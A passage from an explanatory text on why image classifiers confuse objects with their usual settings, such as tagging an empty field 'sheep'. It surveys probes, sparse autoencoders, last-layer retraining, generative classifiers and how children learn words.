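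The scale of the numbers also matters. Suppose the network records a field as 2 instead of 1. The field weight then grows twice as fast as the wool weight in training, and it multiplies a number twice as large, so the field counts four times as much as the wool. The probe then labels the empty field "sheep" and fails to detect the sheep indoors. Training the probe on equal numbers of all four kinds of picture solves the problem, because the field then no longer helps to predict the label and its weight stays at zero.

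| Picture | Trained on two kinds | Trained on two kinds, field recorded as 2 | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep in a field | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Sheep, no field | 50% | 8% | 98% |
| Field, no sheep | 50% | 92% | 2% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The embedding's wool number is perfect in every column, so a probe that depends on the setting may reveal more about the pictures it was trained on than about the network.

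A concept vector from such a probe would also exaggerate how much "sheep" matters to the tagger. The tagger's weights are 1 for wool and 3 for the field, so a step of length 1 in the wool direction raises its score by 1. A step of the same length in the mixed direction, halfway between wool and field, raises it by (1 + 3)/√2, or about 2.8, and three quarters of that increase comes from the field.

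### Different pictures, different explanations

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the choice of pictures affects an explanation. They took a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice with the same methods, once using ADE20k, a collection of 19,733 photographs in which people have labelled the objects, and once using 10,103 photographs from a similar collection, Pascal.

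The simplest method predicts the network's answers from the objects that people have labelled in each picture. With ADE20k, the most important objects for the answer "tree farm" were tree, hedge, land, path and pole. With Pascal, they were tree, tent, sheep, mountain and rock. For "corn field", dog was an important object with Pascal but not with ADE20k. The network was the same both times, so it can't have relied on sheep in one analysis but not the other. Presumably, Pascal's photographs of sheep tend to show landscapes that the network classifies as tree farms.

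Concept vectors varied just as much. The researchers trained vectors for 32 concepts on each collection and compared their directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average cosine was only about 0.08, and the two vectors for "rock" were almost exactly at right angles. The vectors still worked well on their own collections. Given a picture with the concept and one without it, a vector scored the picture with the concept higher about 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal.

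Two vectors with a low cosine similarity don't necessarily track different things. An embedding has hundreds of numbers, and many directions may separate rocks from everything else about equally well, so which one a probe finds depends partly on chance. Comparing vectors trained on separate halves of one collection would show how much of the mismatch is due to chance. But the pictures also differed between collections. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's photographs and 0.5% of ADE20k's, probably alongside different things.

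Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using pictures similar to those the network was trained on. This is sensible for describing how a network behaves on familiar material, but it doesn't help distinguish the network's response to sheep from its response to grass, because similar pictures will also include hardly any sheep in places without grass, such as kitchens.

They also found that the objects in an explanation are often harder to recognise than the scene they are meant to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" listed toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom. The comparison somewhat favours scenes, since a whole network had learned them, while only a linear probe on another network's embeddings had learned the objects. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a network finds the objects first and works out the scene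 from them, since it may recognise a pasture without detecting any of the sheep.

### Neurons for words and drawings

Researchers can check a network's existing neurons before training a new variable. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described neurons in CLIP that responded to photographs of a thing, drawings of it and its written name. The best-known one responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The researchers also stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

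A neuron like this seems closer to a concept than a detector of hairy legs would be, because it responds to photographs, drawings and printed letters, whose pixel patterns have little in common. But it may still depend on the setting, which one could test by showing it a cobweb with no spider. A similar neuron for sheep would also respond to the road sign with the word SHEEP on it, so a tagger that used it to report animals would make mistakes.

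Later work suggests that single neurons are a poor place to look for concepts, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ramaswamy and colleagues used an automatic method to label 123 neurons in their scene network, and 60 got very different labels depending on whether the method used the ADE20k or Pascal image collection. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Most of the 60 neurons responded too weakly to the other collection's concept to be detecting both, so the labels themselves are also unreliable.

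Mixing things together lets a network record more things than its embedding has numbers. An embedding with 768 numbers can record many thousands of things as overlapping directions, as long as only a few are present at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a second network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

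*h* ≈ *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>*m*</sub>*d*<sub>*m*</sub>

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *z* shows how strongly that direction is present in this embedding. Researchers call these entries features. No *z* can be negative, and nearly all of them are zero. In a common design, the autoencoder computes them as

*z* = TopK(*W*(*h* − *b*))

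where *W* holds a list of weights for each feature, *b* is a constant list of numbers, and TopK keeps the *k* largest results and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and the directions to make the squared difference between *h* and the sum as small as possible.

Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels, whereas a probe can only look for something that people have thought of and labelled. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) gives this limit as a reason for using sparse autoencoders instead. Researchers name the autoencoder's features afterwards, usually by looking at the pictures that activate them most. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which applied the technique to CLIP and DINOv2, treats features as hypotheses for further testing.

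Doing without labels doesn't remove the problem of lopsided pictures. Suppose an autoencoder may use only one feature for each of the invented tagger's embeddings. It can reconstruct all of them perfectly with three directions: (1, 1) for a sheep in a field, (1, 0) for a sheep elsewhere and (0, 1) for an empty field. The first number in the embedding is 1 for every sheep, but none of the autoencoder's features is active for every sheep. The one that seems to stand for "sheep", (1, 0), is inactive when the sheep is in a field. An autoencoder allowed to use two features at once could separate sheep from field, but nothing in its training would require it to.

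Real autoencoders have related faults. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists three: one concept may be split among several features, a general feature may fail to activate in cases that more specialised features cover, and things that usually occur together may merge into one feature. Järve and colleagues add that features may change when the autoencoder is retrained. A missing "sheep" feature is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't encode sheep.

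### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a large sparse autoencoder on DINOv2's embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 divides a picture into 256 patches and gives each an embedding of 768 numbers, plus five embeddings for the picture as a whole. The autoencoder approximated each embedding as a sum of about eight features from a dictionary of 32,000. To make the features more stable, the researchers required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real embeddings. The sums reproduced more than 88% of the variation in the embeddings, but the variation they missed could include information about a small, distant sheep.

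DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, without labels or captions, so it has no word for anything. The word "rabbit" enters only when someone trains a linear classifier on top, and it then consists of a list of weights, *w*<sub>rabbit</sub>. Since the classifier only adds and multiplies, its score is a sum of contributions from individual features:

average contribution of feature *i* to "rabbit" = average of *z*<sub>*i*</sub> × (*d*<sub>*i*</sub>·*w*<sub>rabbit</sub>)

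The researchers used this to rank the features for each label. Many of the top features responded to objects or their parts. But for rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three fired nearly everywhere in the picture except on the animal. It stopped firing when the animal was removed, so it wasn't an ordinary background feature. Fel and colleagues call such features "Elsewhere" concepts and summarize their meaning as "not the object, but the object exists".

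A vision transformer mixes information between patches, as the ImageNet-OOC1k results also suggested, so a feature on a patch of grass can depend on a rabbit. Spreading the evidence may help the classifier, which uses the average of all the patch embeddings. A rabbit that fills a tenth of the picture would contribute only a tenth of that average if the other patches recorded nothing about it. Fel and colleagues conjecture that spreading the evidence also helps when the animal is partly hidden.

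Heatmaps of these features can mislead. A heatmap colours each patch of an image by how strongly a feature fires there. For the rabbit feature, it highlights the lawn and leaves the rabbit dark. Because this feature ranks near the top for "rabbit", a reader could wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by the lawn.

The researchers checked this by covering random parts of the picture and measuring the feature again, 8,000 times for each explanation. The importance of a patch is the feature's average activation over all the masks that left that patch visible. Suppose that the rabbit fits into one patch, that each mask hides half of the patches, and that the feature's activation is 1 when the rabbit is visible and 0 when it is hidden. The rabbit's patch then gets an importance of 1. A patch of lawn gets 0.5, because the rabbit is visible in half of the masks that show that patch.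 The resulting map therefore highlights the rabbit, although the feature is never active there.

This suggests that such a feature is active when there is a rabbit and inactive when there isn't, which is part of what an encoding of "rabbit" requires. The feature also contributes to the classifier's score, because of how that score is calculated. But the evidence is mainly a handful of pictures. Fel and colleagues report the pattern "across a wide range of ImageNet classes" without counting how many labels have such a feature or measuring how reliably it disappears. Masking a rabbit in its own photograph also doesn't test whether the feature would activate for a rabbit in a kitchen, or just as strongly for a cat on the same lawn. If the cat would activate it just as strongly, the feature encodes "there is an animal here" and the classifier has to get the species from somewhere else.

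The researchers may also claim too much when they describe these features as a kind of spatial logic. If every patch carries some information about the main object, an autoencoder limited to about eight features per patch could save space by using a single feature for "background in a picture of a rabbit". That feature would behave as they describe even if the network had not learned anything like negation.

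Such features complicate one test of whether a classifier relies on the setting. If the classifier gets worse when the background patches are deleted from DINOv2's last layer, the cause could be the loss of information about the rabbit that the network had stored in those patches.

### Where a feature fires and what causes it

Most features are most active at the image patches that cause their activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of a large version of CLIP. They traced each feature's activation back through the network to the patches that contributed most to it. They inspected 100 features per layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches didn't match the patches that caused the activation. There were very few in the early layers and about 14% in layer 22, near the end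 of the network.

One feature, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. The tracing led to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. To check the tracing, they added patches to a blank picture in order of supposed importance and watched how quickly the feature recovered. It recovered faster with the patches found by tracing than with those where the feature was most active.

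The 14% figure is rough because the judgements were subjective and the researchers took the first 100 features in each dictionary. They used a nested autoencoder, in which the earliest features have to reconstruct the embedding on their own before later ones add detail. Those early features may be broader than the rest, and so more likely to activate away from what causes them.

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, sorted CLIP's features automatically. They cropped a picture twice, moving the crop by one patch in each direction, so that most patches appeared in both versions with identical pixels. Then they compared where each feature fired within the shared area. A feature that responds to something in a particular place should fire on the same patches in both versions. Most features did, and the researchers call these local. They call features that fired on different patches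 global. Between 15% and 32% of the features were global, depending on the version of CLIP.

The global features fire mainly on a few patches with unusually large embeddings. Earlier studies found that such patches tend to lie in plain background areas and hold information about the whole picture. A heatmap of a global feature may therefore highlight a bit of sky unrelated to the feature's meaning, and a different bit if the image shifts slightly.

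A local feature can respond to grass, and a global one can indicate that there is a sheep somewhere in the picture, so the two groups can't simply be equated with settings and objects. Ro and colleagues removed each group of features from the patch embeddings in turn and trained new linear probes to name the object in ImageNet photographs.

| Version of CLIP | All features | Global features removed | Local features removed |
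|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| L/14 | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| L/14, larger pictures | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

Removing either group left most of the accuracy intact, so information about the object isn't confined to one of them. In the last row, both removals improved the result. Removing features can't add information, so the remaining embeddings must have been easier for a linear probe to use. The groups did differ on a task that requires labeling every pixel. On the smallest model, the score fell from 25.9 to 11.7 without the local features and hardly changed without the global ones.

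The researchers trained a new probe after each removal, so these results show what a probe can extract from the altered embeddings, not which features CLIP itself uses to match pictures with captions. The removal was also incomplete because it left in place the part of each embedding that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

### Features for what is missing

An animal that isn't in the picture can also be informative. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as encoding the absence of something if adding that thing to the picture lowers the neuron's activation. In their example, a classifier has to tell an Irish setter from other dogs. A setter's snout is evidence for the label, and so is the absence of any other breed's snout.

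A network can build such a neuron from a positive weight on one thing and a negative weight on another. The invented tagger could have a neuron for empty fields:

*e* = max(0, field − wool)

This is 1 for a field without sheep and 0 for the other three kinds of picture. If the tagger's last step gave *e* a weight of −3, the score for an empty field would fall from 1 to −2, and *p* from 0.73 to 0.12. The sheep in the field would keep its score of 2. This would correct the wrong tag on the hillside but leave the other tags unchanged, so the tagger would still miss the sheep indoors. To learn that weight, the tagger would need enough training pictures of empty fields labelled as empty, and captions rarely provide that label.

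Standard tools for explaining networks tend to miss neurons that respond to the absence of a feature. A map of the pixels that contributed to an answer can only mark what is in the picture, so a map for "Irish setter" made from photographs of setters can't show that the network uses the absence of other breeds' snouts as evidence. Another common method is to search for the picture that activates a neuron most, but for an absence neuron, that picture lacks the relevant feature. Hesse and colleagues propose computing the "Irish setter" map on photographs of other dogs, where the wrong snouts show up as evidence against the label, and searching for the picture that activates the neuron least. They report that ImageNet classifiers use absences, especially to separate similar categories.

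Their definition requires evidence that an object's presence suppresses the neuron. Some earlier methods label a neuron "not sheep" if it fires only outside the areas people have marked as sheep. A neuron that responds to sky would get that label, even if adding a sheep didn't change its activation.

The definition also helps to describe the off-object features in DINOv2. Adding a rabbit to an empty lawn turns the rabbit feature on across the lawn, except on the patches the rabbit covers. The feature therefore encodes something like the absence of a rabbit from a single patch, not from the whole picture, so Fel and colleagues' term "learned negation" applies only to individual patches.

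### Removing the object to test a feature

The most direct way to find out whether a feature responds to the setting alone is to remove the object and see if the feature turns off. Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing program to remove one kind of object from each of a set of COCO photographs, leaving the rest of the scene. Their collection has 2,534 before-and-after pairs covering 79 kinds of object.

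Removing the objects cleanly was again difficult. People rejected 903 (36%) of the 2,504 edited pictures that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still there. The final collection contains only pairs that a person approved.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on CLIP's embeddings of whole COCO pictures. For each kind of object, they looked for the feature, or group of up to three features, whose activity best matched the human labels. Then they counted how often the matched features were active before the removal and inactive after it, and subtracted how often the opposite happened.

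Matching the labels isn't enough. Across all the autoencoders, a better match with the labels didn't predict a better response to removal, and for single features the correlation was negative. Larger dictionaries matched the labels more and more closely, but for three of the four types of autoencoder, the response to removal improved only until the dictionary had about 500 to 1,000 features or somewhat more, and then declined.

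A feature can match the label "sheep" well by firing for hillsides, because most of COCO's labelled sheep are presumably outdoors on grass. Such a feature stays active when the sheep is removed. Larger dictionaries probably contain more features of this kind, and they also offer more candidates, so the best match is more likely to be due to chance. The same problem arises when choosing the strongest cue in SpurLens. Klotz and colleagues partly corrected for it by subtracting the match that an untrained autoencoder of the same size achieves. An untrained autoencoder had a removal score close to zero, which is reassuring because some other popular measures hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

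The removal test counts a feature as active if its value is above zero, so a feature that drops from very strong to barely active counts as unchanged. There are about 32 pairs per category on average, too few to draw confident conclusions about a particular object such as sheep. The pairs also only compare an object's usual scene with and without the object, so a feature that responds only to sheep in a field would pass perfectly even though it doesn't respond to sheep in a kitchen.

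To test whether the output depends on a feature, one has to change the feature itself, which Klotz and colleagues suggest as a next step. Removing the object from the picture isn't enough, because that changes everything else in the network too. But it is hard to know how far to change the feature. Fel and colleagues suspect that a concept in DINOv2 is a bounded region of the embedding space rather than a direction that extends without limit. They call their evidence preliminary, but if they are right, raising a "sheep" feature too far would produce an embedding that no real picture has, and we would learn little about sheep from the network's response to it. Retraining only the last layer avoids this problem because it doesn't change the embeddings of real pictures.

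## Retraining tests of whether the object is encoded but not used

When a recogniser tags an empty hillside "sheep", the fault may lie in its embeddings or only in its last layer. Researchers can test this by keeping the rest of the network fixed and training a new last layer on balanced pictures, in which the object appears equally often with and without its usual setting. If the recogniser then does well in unusual settings, the embeddings must already have contained enough information to identify the object.

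The invented tagger would pass this test because its embedding has a separate wool number. It would fail if the embedding held only the sum of wool and field. That sum would be 1 for both a sheep indoors and an empty field, so any last step would give the two pictures the same score and be wrong about one of them.

### Birds on land and water

Most researchers run this test on Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019 and which consists of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. A model has to label each bird "waterbird" or "landbird", and in 95% of the training pictures the background matches the bird's habitat. The two matching combinations of bird and background have 3,498 and 1,057 training pictures, and the two mismatched ones have 184 and 56.

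A recogniser that used only the background would score 95% on pictures mixed in these proportions. Researchers therefore measure accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of bird and background and report the lowest figure, called worst-group accuracy, which would be 0% for this recogniser. They have to know which cue to test for and sort the test pictures by it, so a good score doesn't show whether the recogniser relies on cues that nobody thought of.

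### Replacing the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made the test popular in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took a ResNet-50 already trained to label ImageNet photographs and trained all of it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Then they discarded the last layer and froze the rest. From a separate set of labelled pictures, they kept every example of the rarest combination of bird and background and drew an equal number at random from each of the other three combinations. They fitted a new last layer to the frozen network's embeddings of these pictures, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. They did this for ten random selections and averaged the weights.

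Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the new layer makes less use of a cue that is right 95% of the time. The method also raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that recognisers sort into blond and not blond. Only 1% of the portraits show blond men, so a person's sex becomes a spurious cue for hair colour.

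Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require training a new last layer. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then showed them the same kinds of bird on a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background suits the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background suits the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
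| Background suits the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any pictures of a bird on the wrong background. When the background was removed, its original last layer still labelled at least 94% of each type of bird correctly, so that layer did respond to the bird, but the background often outweighed it. The researchers also found that the score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The invented tagger adds scores in the same way.

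The bottom row shows that a low worst-group score can have other causes. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds can't have learned from those pictures that waterbirds go with water, but it did about as badly on real backgrounds as the network trained on the 95% mix. Some of its errors may come from the clutter of an unfamiliar scene, or from associations it learned on ImageNet.

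### What pretraining may have supplied

ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so these networks may have learned to tell birds apart before training on Waterbirds. In that case, the results show only that training on pictures where the background usually matches the type of bird doesn't erase an encoding of the object, not that such training would produce one.

Pretraining makes a large difference to the scores. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained ordinary networks on Waterbirds from scratch and got a worst-group accuracy of 32.2%. Retraining the last layer gave 31.6%, but they balanced only the two labels, not the backgrounds, so we can't tell whether a last layer retrained with both balanced would have recognized the birds.

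Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks without pretraining on pictures like the digit-and-vehicle pairs of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the spurious cue. The bottom half determined the label, and showed a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in a third. When the top half always agreed with the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on the worst group. With a new last layer, they still classified the lower digits and the clothes with high accuracy, but not the vehicles. When the top half agreed with the label in 99% or 95% of the training pictures, networks given a new last layer classified all three almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

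So a network can fail to encode the object, at least in a form that a last layer can use, if the cue is very simple, the object is hard to recognise and no training picture separates the two. But a few pictures that do separate them seem to make a big difference. If this is true of photographs as well as these small pictures, a network might learn a usable encoding of sheep from a training set with only 1% of its sheep off the grass, even though its original last layer would still rely on the grass.

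### Embeddings that mix the object with the cue

Later work on medical data also found that retraining the last layer only partly solves the problem. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert concluded in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) that the method can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to spurious cues.

One reason may be the way convolutional networks produce their embeddings. Each of the last filters produces a grid with one number for each region of the picture. Many of these networks average each grid into a single number, and these averages make up the embedding. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained such a network on pictures that joined a handwritten digit, as the cue, to a small photograph of the object. They found that the same filter often responded to the digit in one region and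 to the object in another. Averaging merges the two responses, much like the single number for wool plus field.

To measure the mixing, they replaced either the object or the cue with one from another picture and recorded how much the network's output changed. If these changes are *E*<sub>object</sub> and *E*<sub>cue</sub>, the object's share of the influence is

*E*<sub>object</sub> / (*E*<sub>object</sub> + *E*<sub>cue</sub>)

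| Network | Object's share of the influence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| New last layer | 81.6% |
| New last layer and last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| New last layer and weighted average | 95.2% |
| Trained with digits that didn't predict the label | 95.6% |

In the fourth row, Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a weighted one and trained it together with the new last layer on balanced pictures. The weights depend on what each region contains, so the network can give little weight to regions that contain the digit. The information about the object was therefore available one step before the embedding. These pictures suit the method, though, because the object and the cue occupy separate halves, whereas grass usually surrounds a sheep in a photo.

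In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) fitted simple classifiers to the outputs of earlier layers and compared them with a new last layer. On Waterbirds, with plenty of pictures from outside the lopsided training set, the next-to-last layer's output did about as well as the last embedding (94.0% against 93.9%). But on MultiCelebA, a version of the portrait task with several spurious cues at once, earlier layers improved worst-group accuracy by 6.3 points, and by 27 points when the researchers used at most 3% of the extra pictures.

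Earlier layers helped even when the new classifier was trained only on the original, unbalanced pictures. Worst-group accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and from 20.8% to 46.0% on MultiCelebA. Uselis and Oh did, however, use pictures from outside the training set to choose the best layer. If a new last layer fails, the network may still have encoded the object in an earlier layer and partly lost that information before the embedding.

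### The new labels

A successful repair doesn't show that the original network had a concept of a waterbird. The new layer is a linear probe that replaces the last layer, and a probe's result depends on the pictures used to fit it. The balanced pictures provide evidence that the background doesn't matter, and the first training set provided little of that evidence.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested how much of the improvement comes from those pictures. Earlier studies had reported gains even when the pictures for the new layer seemed as unbalanced as the original ones, which suggested that training in two stages might itself help. Hill and colleagues tested one explanation for why it might and found no support for it. They then varied the balance in both stages, from one unusual picture for every 20 usual ones to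 equal numbers. A new last layer improved results significantly only when its pictures were better balanced than the network's original training set. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance.

Retraining the last layer can also make a network less robust. In *BiasFlow* (2026), Deng, Lin and Yang took a network trained on the blond-hair task with GroupDRO, a method that concentrates on whichever group the network is doing worst on. The network was fairly robust, with a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. They froze it and fitted a new last layer on the ordinary, unbalanced portraits. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as for a network trained without any correction (40.0%). A separate probe predicted the person's sex from the embeddings with 92.5% accuracy.

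The same embeddings can therefore support a rule based mostly on hair or one that relies heavily on sex, depending on the pictures used to fit the last layer. The embeddings alone don't determine whether a label stands for hair or sex. The same would be true of a sheep recogniser whose embeddings record both the animal and the field.

Deng and colleagues also tried to make the embeddings themselves less dependent on the cue. They added a penalty during training for the distance between the average embeddings of pictures with the same label but different values of the cue:

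penalty = average over labels of |*μ*<sub>label, cue</sub> − *μ*<sub>label, no cue</sub>|² / *d*

Here each *μ* is an average embedding and *d* is the number of values in it. For sheep, the penalty would pull the average for sheep in fields towards the average for sheep elsewhere. In the portrait task, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy with a lopsided last layer from 40.7% to 64.1%, while the probe's accuracy for sex fell from 92.5% to 72.2%. The embeddings still contained a good deal of information about sex, since two groups can have the same average embedding and differ in other ways.

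These experiments also use "encoded" in a rather limited sense. On Waterbirds, the new layer has to separate two groups of birds on two kinds of background. It could do so with a few features, such as bill shape, even if the network has no feature that tracks waterbirds in general. The grey-background results are better evidence about the original network because they use its own last layer, but that layer could also be relying on a few such features.

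### Recognising the object and its setting separately

Balanced pictures are hard to collect, and fitting a last layer to them also discards useful information about the setting. The system that Janouskova and colleagues built to choose between a crop and the whole picture avoids both problems. A detector proposes crops and gives each one a score, *w*, for how much it looks like a complete object of any kind. The recogniser then labels each crop with some confidence, *p*, and the system keeps the crop with the highest *w* × *p*. It uses that crop's label if

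*w*<sub>crop</sub> × *p*<sub>crop</sub> > *w*<sub>max</sub> × *p*<sub>whole</sub>

and the whole picture's label otherwise. *w*<sub>max</sub> is the highest object score in the picture. If the best crop also has that score, the system simply picks the more confident answer. A clear crop of a sheep in a kitchen can therefore override a hesitant "cat" from the whole picture, while a blurred crop of a distant sheep won't override a confident "sheep".

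On a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, worst-group accuracy was 88.5% for whole pictures, 92.1% for crops and 91.4% for the two combined. The combination was most useful where the setting helps identify the object. On FungiTastic, a collection of fungus photographs, accuracy was 47.6% for whole pictures, 45.0% for crops and 48.2% for the two combined. The setting probably helps there because many fungi grow only in certain places.

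The rule depends on the recogniser being less confident when it is wrong. Spawrious, a set of artificial dog pictures, pairs each breed with one kind of background in training and changes the pairing in the test. One recogniser scored 37.9% on whole pictures and 94.3% on crops, but only 83.0% with the two combined, presumably because its whole-picture answers were often confident but wrong. The detector can also choose a bad crop. On HardImageNet, SigLIP 2's accuracy fell from 74.4% on whole pictures to 57.3% on crops, and combining the two only raised it to 73.1%.

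This approach works much better for the sheep in the kitchen than for the empty hillside. If there is no sheep to crop, the detector may propose a rock or a bush, and a confident "sheep" label from the whole picture will still outscore the crop's label. To prevent that, a tagger would have to require support from a crop before naming an animal, but it would then miss flocks too distant for a useful crop.

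### Finding the label that best explains the picture

Another approach changes what the network learns to predict. An ordinary classifier learns *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label *y* given a picture *x*. A generative classifier learns *p*(*x* | *y*), the probability of the whole picture given the label, and then uses Bayes' theorem to choose the label with the largest value of

*p*(*x* | *y*) × *p*(*y*)

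To see why this may weaken the pull of a single cue, suppose that a picture consists of a setting and an animal. Ordinary training tries to make −log *p*(*y* | *x*) small. If the grass alone is enough to give a sheep picture a probability of 0.99, this quantity is already down to 0.01, and learning about the animal can reduce it by at most that much. Generative training tries to reduce

−log *p*(*x* | *y*) = −log *p*(setting | *y*) − log *p*(animal | setting, *y*)

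Learning that sheep pictures contain grass reduces only the first term. To reduce the second, the network has to learn what sheep look like.

Generative classifiers still use the setting, though. If generative and ordinary classifiers both learned the true probabilities exactly, they would give the same answers by Bayes' theorem, and both would label a hillside "sheep" whenever that was the more probable label. The advantage of generative classifiers can only come from what imperfect networks learn from limited data. It should help with a sheep in plain view, where an ordinary network may have failed to use good evidence, but not with flocks too distant to see.

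For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they add random noise to it and have the model estimate the noise once for each possible label. They repeat this with different noise and choose the label with the smallest average squared error, which is an approximate measure of *p*(*x* | *y*). They trained every model from scratch and compared generative classifiers with ordinary ones on five tests.

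| Test | Usual data: ordinary | Usual data: generative | Hard data: ordinary | Hard data: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

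The hard data are slides from a new hospital for Camelyon and the worst group for the other tests. The generative classifiers did better on the hard data in all five tests. On Waterbirds, their results lay on the same trend line as those of ordinary classifiers, so the large gain in worst-group score is about what one would expect from a classifier that is more accurate in general. CelebA is better evidence of a different kind of learning, because the worst-group score improved without higher accuracy on the usual data. But an ordinary classifier trained with equal numbers of blond and other portraits reached a worst-group score of 68.9% on CelebA, almost the same as the generative one.

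Li and colleagues checked their explanation on the comments. The training signal from examples that fit the cue soon faded in the ordinary classifier but stayed strong in the generative one. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference. The diffusion model had about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest ordinary network, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, and the two text classifiers in one comparison were the same size.

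A simple simulation suggests when the method should fail. Li and colleagues generated artificial data with a reliable feature that varied little within each label and a spurious cue that matched the label 90% of the time. A simple generative classifier gave the cue almost no weight after 16 examples, while an ordinary one needed thousands to do the same. When they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both usual and unusual data. Sheep vary much more in appearance than grass does, so the advantage might not carry over to sheep.

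The method is also too slow for most uses at present. The diffusion model has to process each picture several times for every possible label, so a tagger with a vocabulary like Azure's would need thousands of runs per photograph.

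## Learning a word with and without a definition

The lack of a definition can't fully explain the mistaken sheep tags. The network received pictures and labels, and nothing in them stated that a sheep is an animal or that grass is not part of it. But hardly anybody gives children a definition either. They learn "sheep" from hearing people use the word, and many adults who recognise sheep easily would struggle to define them in a way that excludes goats.

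### How children narrow down a word

A parent who says "sheep" in front of a field could mean the animal, its wool, the colour white or the whole view. In the 1980s, the psychologist Ellen Markman proposed that children start by assuming that a new word names a whole object. With this assumption, a child would rule out the grass the first time they heard the word. Markman also proposed that children tend to avoid giving one thing two names, so a child who already knows the word "grass" has another reason not to call the grass "sheep".

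Ordinary taggers make neither assumption. A tagger that scores each word independently can use the same patch of grass as evidence for "grass", "sheep" and "golf", and learning one of these words doesn't stop it from counting the grass as evidence for the others.

The whole-object assumption only helps a child who can already divide a scene into objects, which infants seem able to do early. Studies cited in *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) found that infants keep track of objects that move or pass behind other things, and that young children often extend their first nouns to things of the same shape.

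Children can also learn a word by comparing the occasions on which they hear it. In 2008, Linda Smith and Chen Yu showed infants of 12 and 14 months two objects at a time while playing two made-up words, so the infants couldn't tell from any single trial which word went with which object. Across the trials, each word always came with its own object and only sometimes with any other object. When the infants later heard one of the words, they looked longer at the right object.

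Comparing occasions can only rule out things that vary between them. Smith and Yu arranged their trials so that every wrong object was eventually absent when the word was heard. A child who only ever saw sheep on grass couldn't separate the two this way and would have to rely on something like the whole-object assumption, which a tagger trained on the same scenes doesn't have.

### One child's video

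In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a network can learn by association from what one child saw and heard. They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking hours, from a camera the child wore on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired 37,500 transcribed utterances with 600,000 video frames.

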